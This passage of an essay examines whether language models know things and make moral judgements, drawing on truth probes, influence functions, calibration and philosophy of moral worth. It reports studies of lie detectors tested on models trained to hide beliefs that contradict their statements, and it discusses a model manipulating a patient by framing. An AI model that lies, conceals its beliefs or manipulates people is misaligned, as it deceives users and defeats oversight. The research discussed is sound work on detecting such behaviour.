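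### Strange wording and hidden beliefs

A model that represents whether a statement is true should do so however the statement is worded. Haller and colleagues altered statements by adding typing errors and stray punctuation, translating them into French and Spanish, and putting them in the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They measured how unfamiliar the altered statements were to a model using perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

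Haller and colleagues' probes for one Llama model had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements with ordinary wording. The scores fell as the statements became less familiar. The pattern was much the same across the ten models they tested, though some were far more robust than others. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so the drop wasn't due to using probes on a kind of text they hadn't been trained on. The scores also fell about as fast on questions that the model normally answered correctly. This suggests that a correct answer to a familiarly worded question can rest on a rather fragile representation.

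I would expect a person to find some of these statements harder too.

A reader can restate a garbled sentence before judging whether it is true, and so can a model that is allowed to write before answering. Each probe read the model's activity only at the end of the statement and at a single layer, so information about truth might also have been present elsewhere. But the model's answers also became less accurate when the researchers asked it directly whether the altered statements were true.

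Even an accurate probe may not reveal what a model relies on. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. She can forecast well by reversing whatever he says, but her forecasts aren't his beliefs, since he buys shares based on his own. They adopt the philosopher Harding's three conditions for a pattern of activity to represent something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the system must use the pattern, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong. Marks and Tegmark's interventions provide some evidence of use, because changing the activity changed the model's verdicts.

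More recent tests have been discouraging. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, including two kinds of probe, on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But the probes did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Only a detector that used the models' written reasoning still did well on these, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5. It did well partly because Cooney had used the written reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that present detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

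The difficulty may also come from requiring probes to sort every statement into true or false. If a model has no information about when a village post office opened, its activity shouldn't mark a statement about the date as either. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing methods rest on flawed assumptions, and they propose a probe that can sort statements into more than two categories.

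### Which training documents lie behind an answer?

Instead of examining a network's activity, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents that had influenced its answers. The ideal method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see what changed, but nobody could afford to do this for millions of documents. They estimated the effect instead. If ε is a small extra weight on document x during training, the influence of x on an answer is roughly

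I(x) = d log p(answer) / dε, at ε = 0

A positive score means giving the document more weight would make the answer more probable. In a test of the method on a smaller set of fine-tuning data, removing the most influential documents and retraining the model reduced its accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

Researchers ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two Cohere models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger. For the mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared in the top 500, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents.

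The influential documents for mathematics often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For example, the slope of a line through two points is

slope = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

so the line through (3, 4) and (5, 10) has a slope of 6/2 = 3. A document that helped with one slope problem usually helped with others that used different numbers, and many of the most useful ones contained this formula or computer code that applied it. Documents that helped with one factual question, by contrast, told the model little about another. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) adds some support from experiments, having found that training on sequences generated by simple algorithms improves particular reasoning abilities.

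In the slope problem, the grounds for the model's answer are the two points in the question. The model learned how to use them from its training text, just as the pupil learned to add from her teacher. So for this problem, it seems wrong to object that the model's correct answers are like Gettier cases because the evidence in its training text plays no part in them.

For factual questions, the results show that texts containing the answer often help cause the model to give it. But a text can contain an answer without being good evidence for it. An act of parliament and a pub quiz may both name Canberra as Australia's capital, and Ruis and colleagues' results don't show whether the act had more influence. To find out, someone could test whether official records have more influence per document than casual remarks that give the same answer. If the model merely copied answers, both would have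 the same influence.

Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, would object even if the records had more influence. He argues that training preserves the patterns in text but loses the links between particular claims and the evidence for them. A model can therefore write something that looks like a reference but doesn't point to any source it used. The paper that Claude attributed to Karpathy is an example. But people lose these links too. Most Australians still know that Canberra is the capital, though they have forgotten where they learned it. They can no longer cite their source, which makes their answers harder for others to check.

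The study covered only a small sample of the pretraining text, and its mathematical questions were of kinds the models already answered well. Both models are also much weaker than current ones. A model proving a new theorem may not draw on its training text in the same way as one calculating a slope.

### Can a model tell when it is right?

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models could recognise their own correct answers. They used a method called P(True). As Haller and colleagues describe it, the researchers show a model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and record the probability the model assigns to "true". Larger models could separate correct answers from incorrect ones this way and were better calibrated.

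A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers are right. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first assigns 70 per cent confidence to every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The second assigns 90 per cent confidence to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40 per cent to the other 40, of which 16 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, and users can see from its confidence which answers are more likely to need checking.

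Later results suggest that models have some ability of this second kind, but that it is uneven. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a small Gemma model whose strength before an answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". But when they asked a model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know. In a study of lying, researchers at Anthropic got an average AUC of 0.82 by asking models to classify their own statements as truthful or not, and 0.88 with a model they had trained to be honest. But detecting a lie is a different task from noticing an honest mistake, because a model that lies already has the right answer.

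Sosa's archer has reflective knowledge if she can competently judge which shots are within her range. In the model, the features for known names play part of this role, because they influence whether it attempts an answer. But they respond mainly to whether the name is familiar. An archer who shot whenever she recognised the field would usually do well if she had practised there, but she would also shoot at targets beyond her range, which is the kind of mistake the model made in the Karpathy answer.

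The uncertainty feature has the opposite problem. In Harding's terms, it carries information about correctness, but it is less clear that the model uses it. Ferrando and colleagues studied the feature only on questions that the model went on to answer, so any warning it carried didn't prevent the wrong answers. An archer who registers that a target is too far away and shoots anyway isn't exercising good judgement about her shots.

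Claude's mistaken account of how it adds does not by itself rule out reflective knowledge. An archer with reflective knowledge must grasp that her shot will succeed through skill, but she need not be able to describe what her muscles do. Similarly, a model could judge well which sums it can do while being wrong about how it does them.

A fair test would pair questions a model can answer about a famous person with questions it can't. For example, we could ask which sport Michael Jordan played, and then ask for the name of his first landlord. If the model consistently answered the first kind of question and declined the second for hundreds of famous people, its judgement would have to depend on more than the name. Mathematical proofs already provide a test without names to recognise, and models were still doing badly on it in 2026, when *Beyond Benchmarks* found that they often claimed to have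 proved false statements.

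## Does the question change for moral judgements?

Kant described a shopkeeper who charges fair prices only because it is good for business. He said the shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty but not from duty. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but we have no particular reason to admire him for it.

A chatbot may give correct moral advice without being sensitive to what makes it correct. Suppose Tom asks a chatbot whether he may read his teenage daughter's diary, and it tells him not to. Its answer may depend on what would make reading the diary wrong, such as her wish for privacy and the harm to her trust in him. But it may depend only on what people usually write about diaries, or on what pleased the raters who helped to train it. The answer meets the standard of moral rightness either way.

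Philosophers say that a right act has moral worth if the person who did it deserves credit for its being right. They developed this idea for acts, whereas the chatbot gives a verdict on something Tom did. But an account of moral worth has to explain what it is to get a moral matter right by accident, and we can apply that explanation to verdicts too.

### The reasons that make an act right

The shopkeeper would cheat if it paid, but Arpaly argues in *Moral Worth* that this unreliability isn't why he gets no credit for his honesty. Even if an invisible hand made the profit motive lead reliably to right acts, she says, his honesty would still seem accidental. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a fine novel, though what attracts him to the book has nothing to do with what makes it good.

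Human ratings could put a model in a similar position. If raters always preferred the correct verdict, a model that gave the answers they preferred would always be right, even though their approval isn't what makes it wrong to read someone else's diary.

Arpaly holds that people deserve praise for doing the right thing if they do it for the reasons that make it right. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) defends much the same condition, that a person's motivating reasons must coincide with the reasons that morally justify the act.

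Someone can meet this condition without knowing it. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huckleberry believes this is stealing and decides to turn Jim in, but when the chance comes he can't do it. Arpaly suggests that travelling with Jim led Huckleberry to see him as a person like himself, though he has never put this into words. If that is why Huckleberry can't betray Jim, he deserves praise, even though he thinks he is doing wrong.

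Arpaly also describes the opposite case, in which Ron, an extremist, believes that it is wrong to kill fellow Jews but not generally wrong to kill people. He would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. His verdict is correct and he is sincere about morality, but he is right by accident, because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why it would be wrong to kill her.

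If Arpaly is right, a model's moral vocabulary is weak evidence of what its verdicts depend on. A model could write eloquently about the value of life while its verdicts depended on something as irrelevant as Ron's reason, or explain itself badly, as Claude did with addition, while they depended on the right features. It also wouldn't matter that the model learned from people, as long as the right features now determine its verdicts.

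Singh, in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, thinks this gives credit too easily. He imagines a surgeon, Jack, who saves a stranger from a snakebite because he finds saving lives intrinsically interesting, though he sees nothing morally significant about it. Singh argues that Jack's interest only coincidentally matches what makes his act right. In another case, Anna rightly tells her friend a painful truth, but she cares only about telling the truth and not about her friend's feelings, so she never weighs one against the other. Singh thinks a person deserves credit only if they are moved by sufficient moral reasons, as moral reasons.

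A model whose verdicts depended on harm, but which did not conceive of harm as mattering morally, would be like Jack. Arpaly's account seems to allow it some credit, but Singh's does not. Anna's case is more serious for a model that gives advice, because her method would produce wrong verdicts in other cases. If the truth had been trivial and the pain severe, she would still have told her friend. We can test a model for this fault by keeping the truth the same and making it more painful.

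### Advice from a rabbi, a thief and an aunt

Other philosophers think that an act has moral worth only if the person does it because it is right. Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* that a morally worthy act requires a concern for doing what's right and knowledge that the act is right. A model would then need both, and even people who think models know things may doubt that models have this concern.

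Sinhababu (2024) denies that knowledge is necessary for moral worth. In *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, he imagines two people who text a wise rabbi with moral questions. One gets the rabbi's answer, and the other gets a reply from a thief who stole the rabbi's phone and happens to give the answer the rabbi would have given. Only the first person gains knowledge, but Sinhababu holds that their acts have the same moral worth, since both had good reason to trust the reply.

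This seems right about the two people who asked. But the thief deserves no credit for his answer, and neither would a chatbot that reached the correct verdict by chance. Tom might therefore deserve full moral credit for leaving the diary alone on a chatbot's advice, even if that advice was right only by luck.

Correct advice from someone who knows can still leave the listener without an understanding of why it is correct. Suppose Tom asks a wise aunt instead, and she says only, "No, you mustn't." Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that testimony of this kind can pass on moral knowledge but not moral understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain the reasons and reach the right verdict in similar cases. With only this answer, Tom may not know what to do if he finds his daughter's letters, or if she goes missing and the diary might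 show where she is.

A model that learned only verdicts would be in Tom's position, but its training text also contains the reasons people gave, their objections and many comparisons between cases. Hills's argument therefore leaves open whether a model can acquire moral understanding from text. We can use her argument to test this by seeing what the model does with the letters and the missing daughter.

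Her argument applies more directly to people who use chatbots. Someone who adopts a chatbot's moral verdict without considering the reasons still lacks understanding, however good the chatbot is, even though pupils can learn a fact about evolution from a teacher who doesn't believe it.

Cunningham (2021) holds that moral worth itself requires a similar ability. On his view, the person must know how to respond to the kind of reasons that make the act right. He recognises that this view risks collapsing into reliabilism, which would bring back the problem of the reliably honest shopkeeper. To avoid this, he treats the know-how as successful by its nature.

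### Learning ethics by watching people

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, argues that machines could become sensitive to ethical concerns in much the way children do. He defines this sensitivity as a robust, reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately. Young children get little explicit moral teaching, but they spend many hours watching people and predicting what they will do next. To predict well, a child has to work out what other people want and believe, which also helps her recognise when someone has been harmed and when someone meant to do harm.

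Railton cites evidence from a range of cultures that three- and four-year-olds will question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Since children don't simply adopt the values of the adults around them, he doubts that we should design machines merely to match the values of the people they meet.

Railton's account makes it plausible that predicting human behaviour could teach a model which features matter morally. But the model might not give those features any weight, just as a confidence trickster can predict what his victims want and believe without caring about them. Railton acknowledges that manipulative people can do well by exploiting others, but argues that they are bad at building the cooperative communities on which human intelligence depends. A model trained on text hasn't had to build such a community. It has also only read about sharing toys, getting hurt and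 making up after quarrels, which children experience firsthand.

Railton's polls of his students suggest that people's moral verdicts can contain information they can't put into words. About 80 per cent said one should divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. But about 75 per cent said one shouldn't push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Some psychologists explain the difference by our horror at using physical force. Railton therefore tried a case where you beckon to a man across the track, so that he steps in front of the trolley and stops it. Between 60 and 70 per cent said one shouldn't beckon, although doing so takes no physical force.

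He then asked whether the students would trust a roommate who had done these things. Most said that diverting the trolley would make no difference, but that pushing or beckoning would make them trust the roommate less. Railton suggests that people judge these acts partly by considering what kind of person would do them. He says that classroom polls are only suggestive, but if his explanation is right, a model that learned the pattern in people's verdicts might respond to something real that few of them had mentioned.

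At first, 35 per cent of the students approved of programming a self-driving car to hit a wall, killing its passenger, to avoid five pedestrians. Over the years, that figure rose to 65 per cent. If we had graded a model by the majority verdict, approval would have counted as wrong for the earlier classes and right for the later ones.

### Testing for moral competence

Most existing tests grade models roughly this way. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe that evaluations focus mainly on whether models can match human judgements. Models now give impressive answers to moral questions. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says that models are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". According to the philosopher Joshua May, recent studies found that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* column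 The Ethicist.

May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others replied to such claims in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). According to an article from May's university (UAB Reporter, 2026), they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The shopkeeper in Kant's example shows moral performance without moral competence.

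Models may give good answers to moral questions without moral reasoning, because they were trained on the well-known dilemmas and what experts wrote about them. They are also good at predicting what people want to hear. May and his colleagues therefore want new questions on which these shortcuts fail. One of theirs involves artificial insemination that makes a man both father and half-brother to a child, as when he donates sperm so that his own father and stepmother can have a baby. A model that relied on resemblance to familiar cases might condemn this as incest, although no relatives have had sex. There may be other objections to the plan, but the model would have to identify them.

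They also propose varying each question. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. We could vary Tom's question in the same way.

| Change to Tom's question | Morally relevant? |
|---|---|
| His daughter has asked him to read the diary | Yes |
| She has been missing since last night | Yes |
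| The diary is green instead of blue | No |
| Tom is asking on a Tuesday | No |
| He wants the answer as multiple choice | No |

Varying four relevant details and four irrelevant ones, each with two settings, gives 2⁸ = 256 versions of the question, and people are unlikely to have discussed many of them. A model that just copied the advice never to read diaries would still answer correctly when the colour or the weekday changed, but not when the daughter was missing. Other considerations may outweigh a relevant change and leave the verdict the same, so testers should also record how strong the model's verdict is.

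The last row describes a known weakness. UAB Reporter quotes the paper's account of a study in which models gave substantially different answers, some directly opposite, when they had to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list. If a model's moral judgement depends on the format of the question, moral reasons alone don't determine it.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object to tests that pick out the morally relevant features for the model. If the question says that Tom's daughter begged him never to open her diary, whoever wrote it has already picked out a fact that matters. The test would be harder and more realistic if it mentioned her request once in a long account of the family's holiday and left the model to identify it as relevant.

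May doesn't believe present systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. The format effects are some evidence for his view of present systems. But if nobody has adequate tests for moral competence, as he says, then the case against models having it is also incomplete.

### When the answer key may be wrong

Somebody still has to decide which features are relevant in these tests. Everyone agrees that the weekday is irrelevant, but people disagree about how much it matters whether a victim is human or a pig. May and his colleagues recognise that morality varies between cultures and suggest an international effort to develop tests suited to each. This would help a model give appropriate advice in different places, but we still wouldn't know what to do if a whole culture was wrong.

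Huckleberry Finn's neighbours were wrong about slavery. A model trained only on what they wrote would probably have told him to turn Jim in, and they would have marked its answer correct. Counting more of their opinions would have made the wrong answer more likely, because majority voting strengthens errors that most people share. We can check a factual answer against an official record, and we can run a program that checks each step of a proof. Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that we never get this kind of empirical feedback in ethics. We can observe that people have come to agree on a moral judgement, but that doesn't show they are right.

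We can check some parts of moral arguments. Huckleberry's neighbours relied on claims about what enslaved people were like, many of which were plainly false. Their views also conflicted with principles they applied to one another. A model that detected these falsehoods and conflicts could correct some of the errors in its training text, especially if the text also included objections to them.

Evolution may have given us errors that are harder to find. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss what this would mean for attempts to make AI systems act on human values. They introduce the idea with a case inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any justification for it.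 A debunking argument says something similar about our values:

1. Natural selection significantly shaped our values.
2. Natural selection does not track moral truth.
3. Therefore, our values are unjustified.

Natural selection favours whatever helps creatures to leave descendants. If loyalty to one's own group helped, people would tend to feel that loyalty was right, whether or not it was. Local debunking arguments target only certain values, such as favouring ourselves or our own species, while global ones target all our moral values.

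If a global argument succeeds, any correct moral verdicts that people reach are correct by luck, and so are those of a model that learned from them. Copying people more accurately won't help, just as you wouldn't improve a belief about baobabs by learning it from someone who had taken the pill. Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments extremely controversial and don't claim that they succeed. One common objection is that the same reasoning would undermine too many of our other beliefs. The local arguments seem more plausible, and they leave us some values we can use to correct the rest.

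Even so, Dale and Saad see a dilemma in training a model by imitation. If the people it imitates don't respond properly to debunking arguments, it won't learn to either. If we want it to imitate people who do, we have to decide who they are, and the experts disagree. There may also be too few good examples to train a large model. Dale and Saad think it would be better to teach the model to seek a person's approval before any high-stakes action. That could prevent some disasters, but it relies on the judgement of people whose values are in doubt.

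### If people make the standard

A different reply is that human practice partly determines what is right. Nobody tries to debunk etiquette by pointing out that table manners have a history, because different manners would have been correct if people had developed different attitudes. The philosopher Sharon Street defends a similar view of morality, a form of constructivism on which the moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral attitudes.

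Canberra would still be Australia's capital even if everyone wrote that it was Sydney, but there may be no moral facts that are independent of us in this way. If so, a model that learned our moral attitudes would have learned part of what makes moral verdicts correct.

However, constructivism doesn't make every common opinion true. In a simple version that Dale and Saad describe, the moral facts are what people would settle on if they reflected with full information. Suppose someone believes wasting food is always wrong. If she would give up this belief once she knew how evolution had produced it, it is false even by the constructivist's standard. Constructivists also need to allow for moral mistakes if they want to say that the abolition of slavery was progress.

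A model that copies people's written verdicts can still go wrong, because those verdicts may differ from the ones people would reach on reflection. To track the constructivist's standard, a model would have to learn how people reconsider their views as well as what their views are. Dale and Saad add that constructivism is itself a claim about morality whose truth doesn't depend on our attitudes, so a debunking argument might apply to it too.

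### Extending honesty to new cases

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is concerned with cases that human practice hasn't settled. Suppose a grieving man asks a chatbot to speak as his dead grandmother, then asks, "Are you proud of me?" An actor who says "yes" on stage isn't lying, but the man may half believe the answer. People have rarely had to decide whether a chatbot that says "yes" here is being dishonest.

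Philosophers often work on problems like this by comparing their intuitions about particular cases with general principles, and revising one or the other until the two fit together. Carlsmith thinks that advanced AI systems will have to do the same, often in situations very unlike those in their training. Past examples of honesty won't settle the matter by themselves, because a model might have learned a slightly different concept, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", that agrees with honesty in all the familiar cases. The woman's past sums fitted both plus and quus in the same way.

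Nearly everyone agrees that someone who answers 5 to 68 + 57 hasn't added. But Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend our ethical concepts. Two people who share most of their moral views might reasonably disagree about medical experiments on pigs. We may still want a model to extend our concepts as we would on reflection, simply because that way is ours. If so, we would be teaching it something more like a culture's habits than like mathematics.

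This makes imitation more important, but the model should imitate how people think about new cases. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to know how people would do this, and worries mainly about whether the systems will do it themselves. Such a system could predict exactly what a careful person would call dishonest and still act on schmonesty.

He doesn't think a model's concepts have to match ours perfectly. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters, and a model whose idea of honesty differs slightly from ours might be too. It doesn't take subtle philosophy to recognise that many of the worst things an AI system could do, such as killing people, are wrong. When a model is unsure about a new case, it can often ask someone.

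Asking the person affected works less well when the question is about manipulation. Suppose a model is helping a patient decide about an operation and can predict that she will agree if it describes the benefits first and refuse if it describes the risks first. Every statement would be true in either order. The model could ask her which order she considers fair, but it might also be able to predict how its phrasing of that question would affect her answer.
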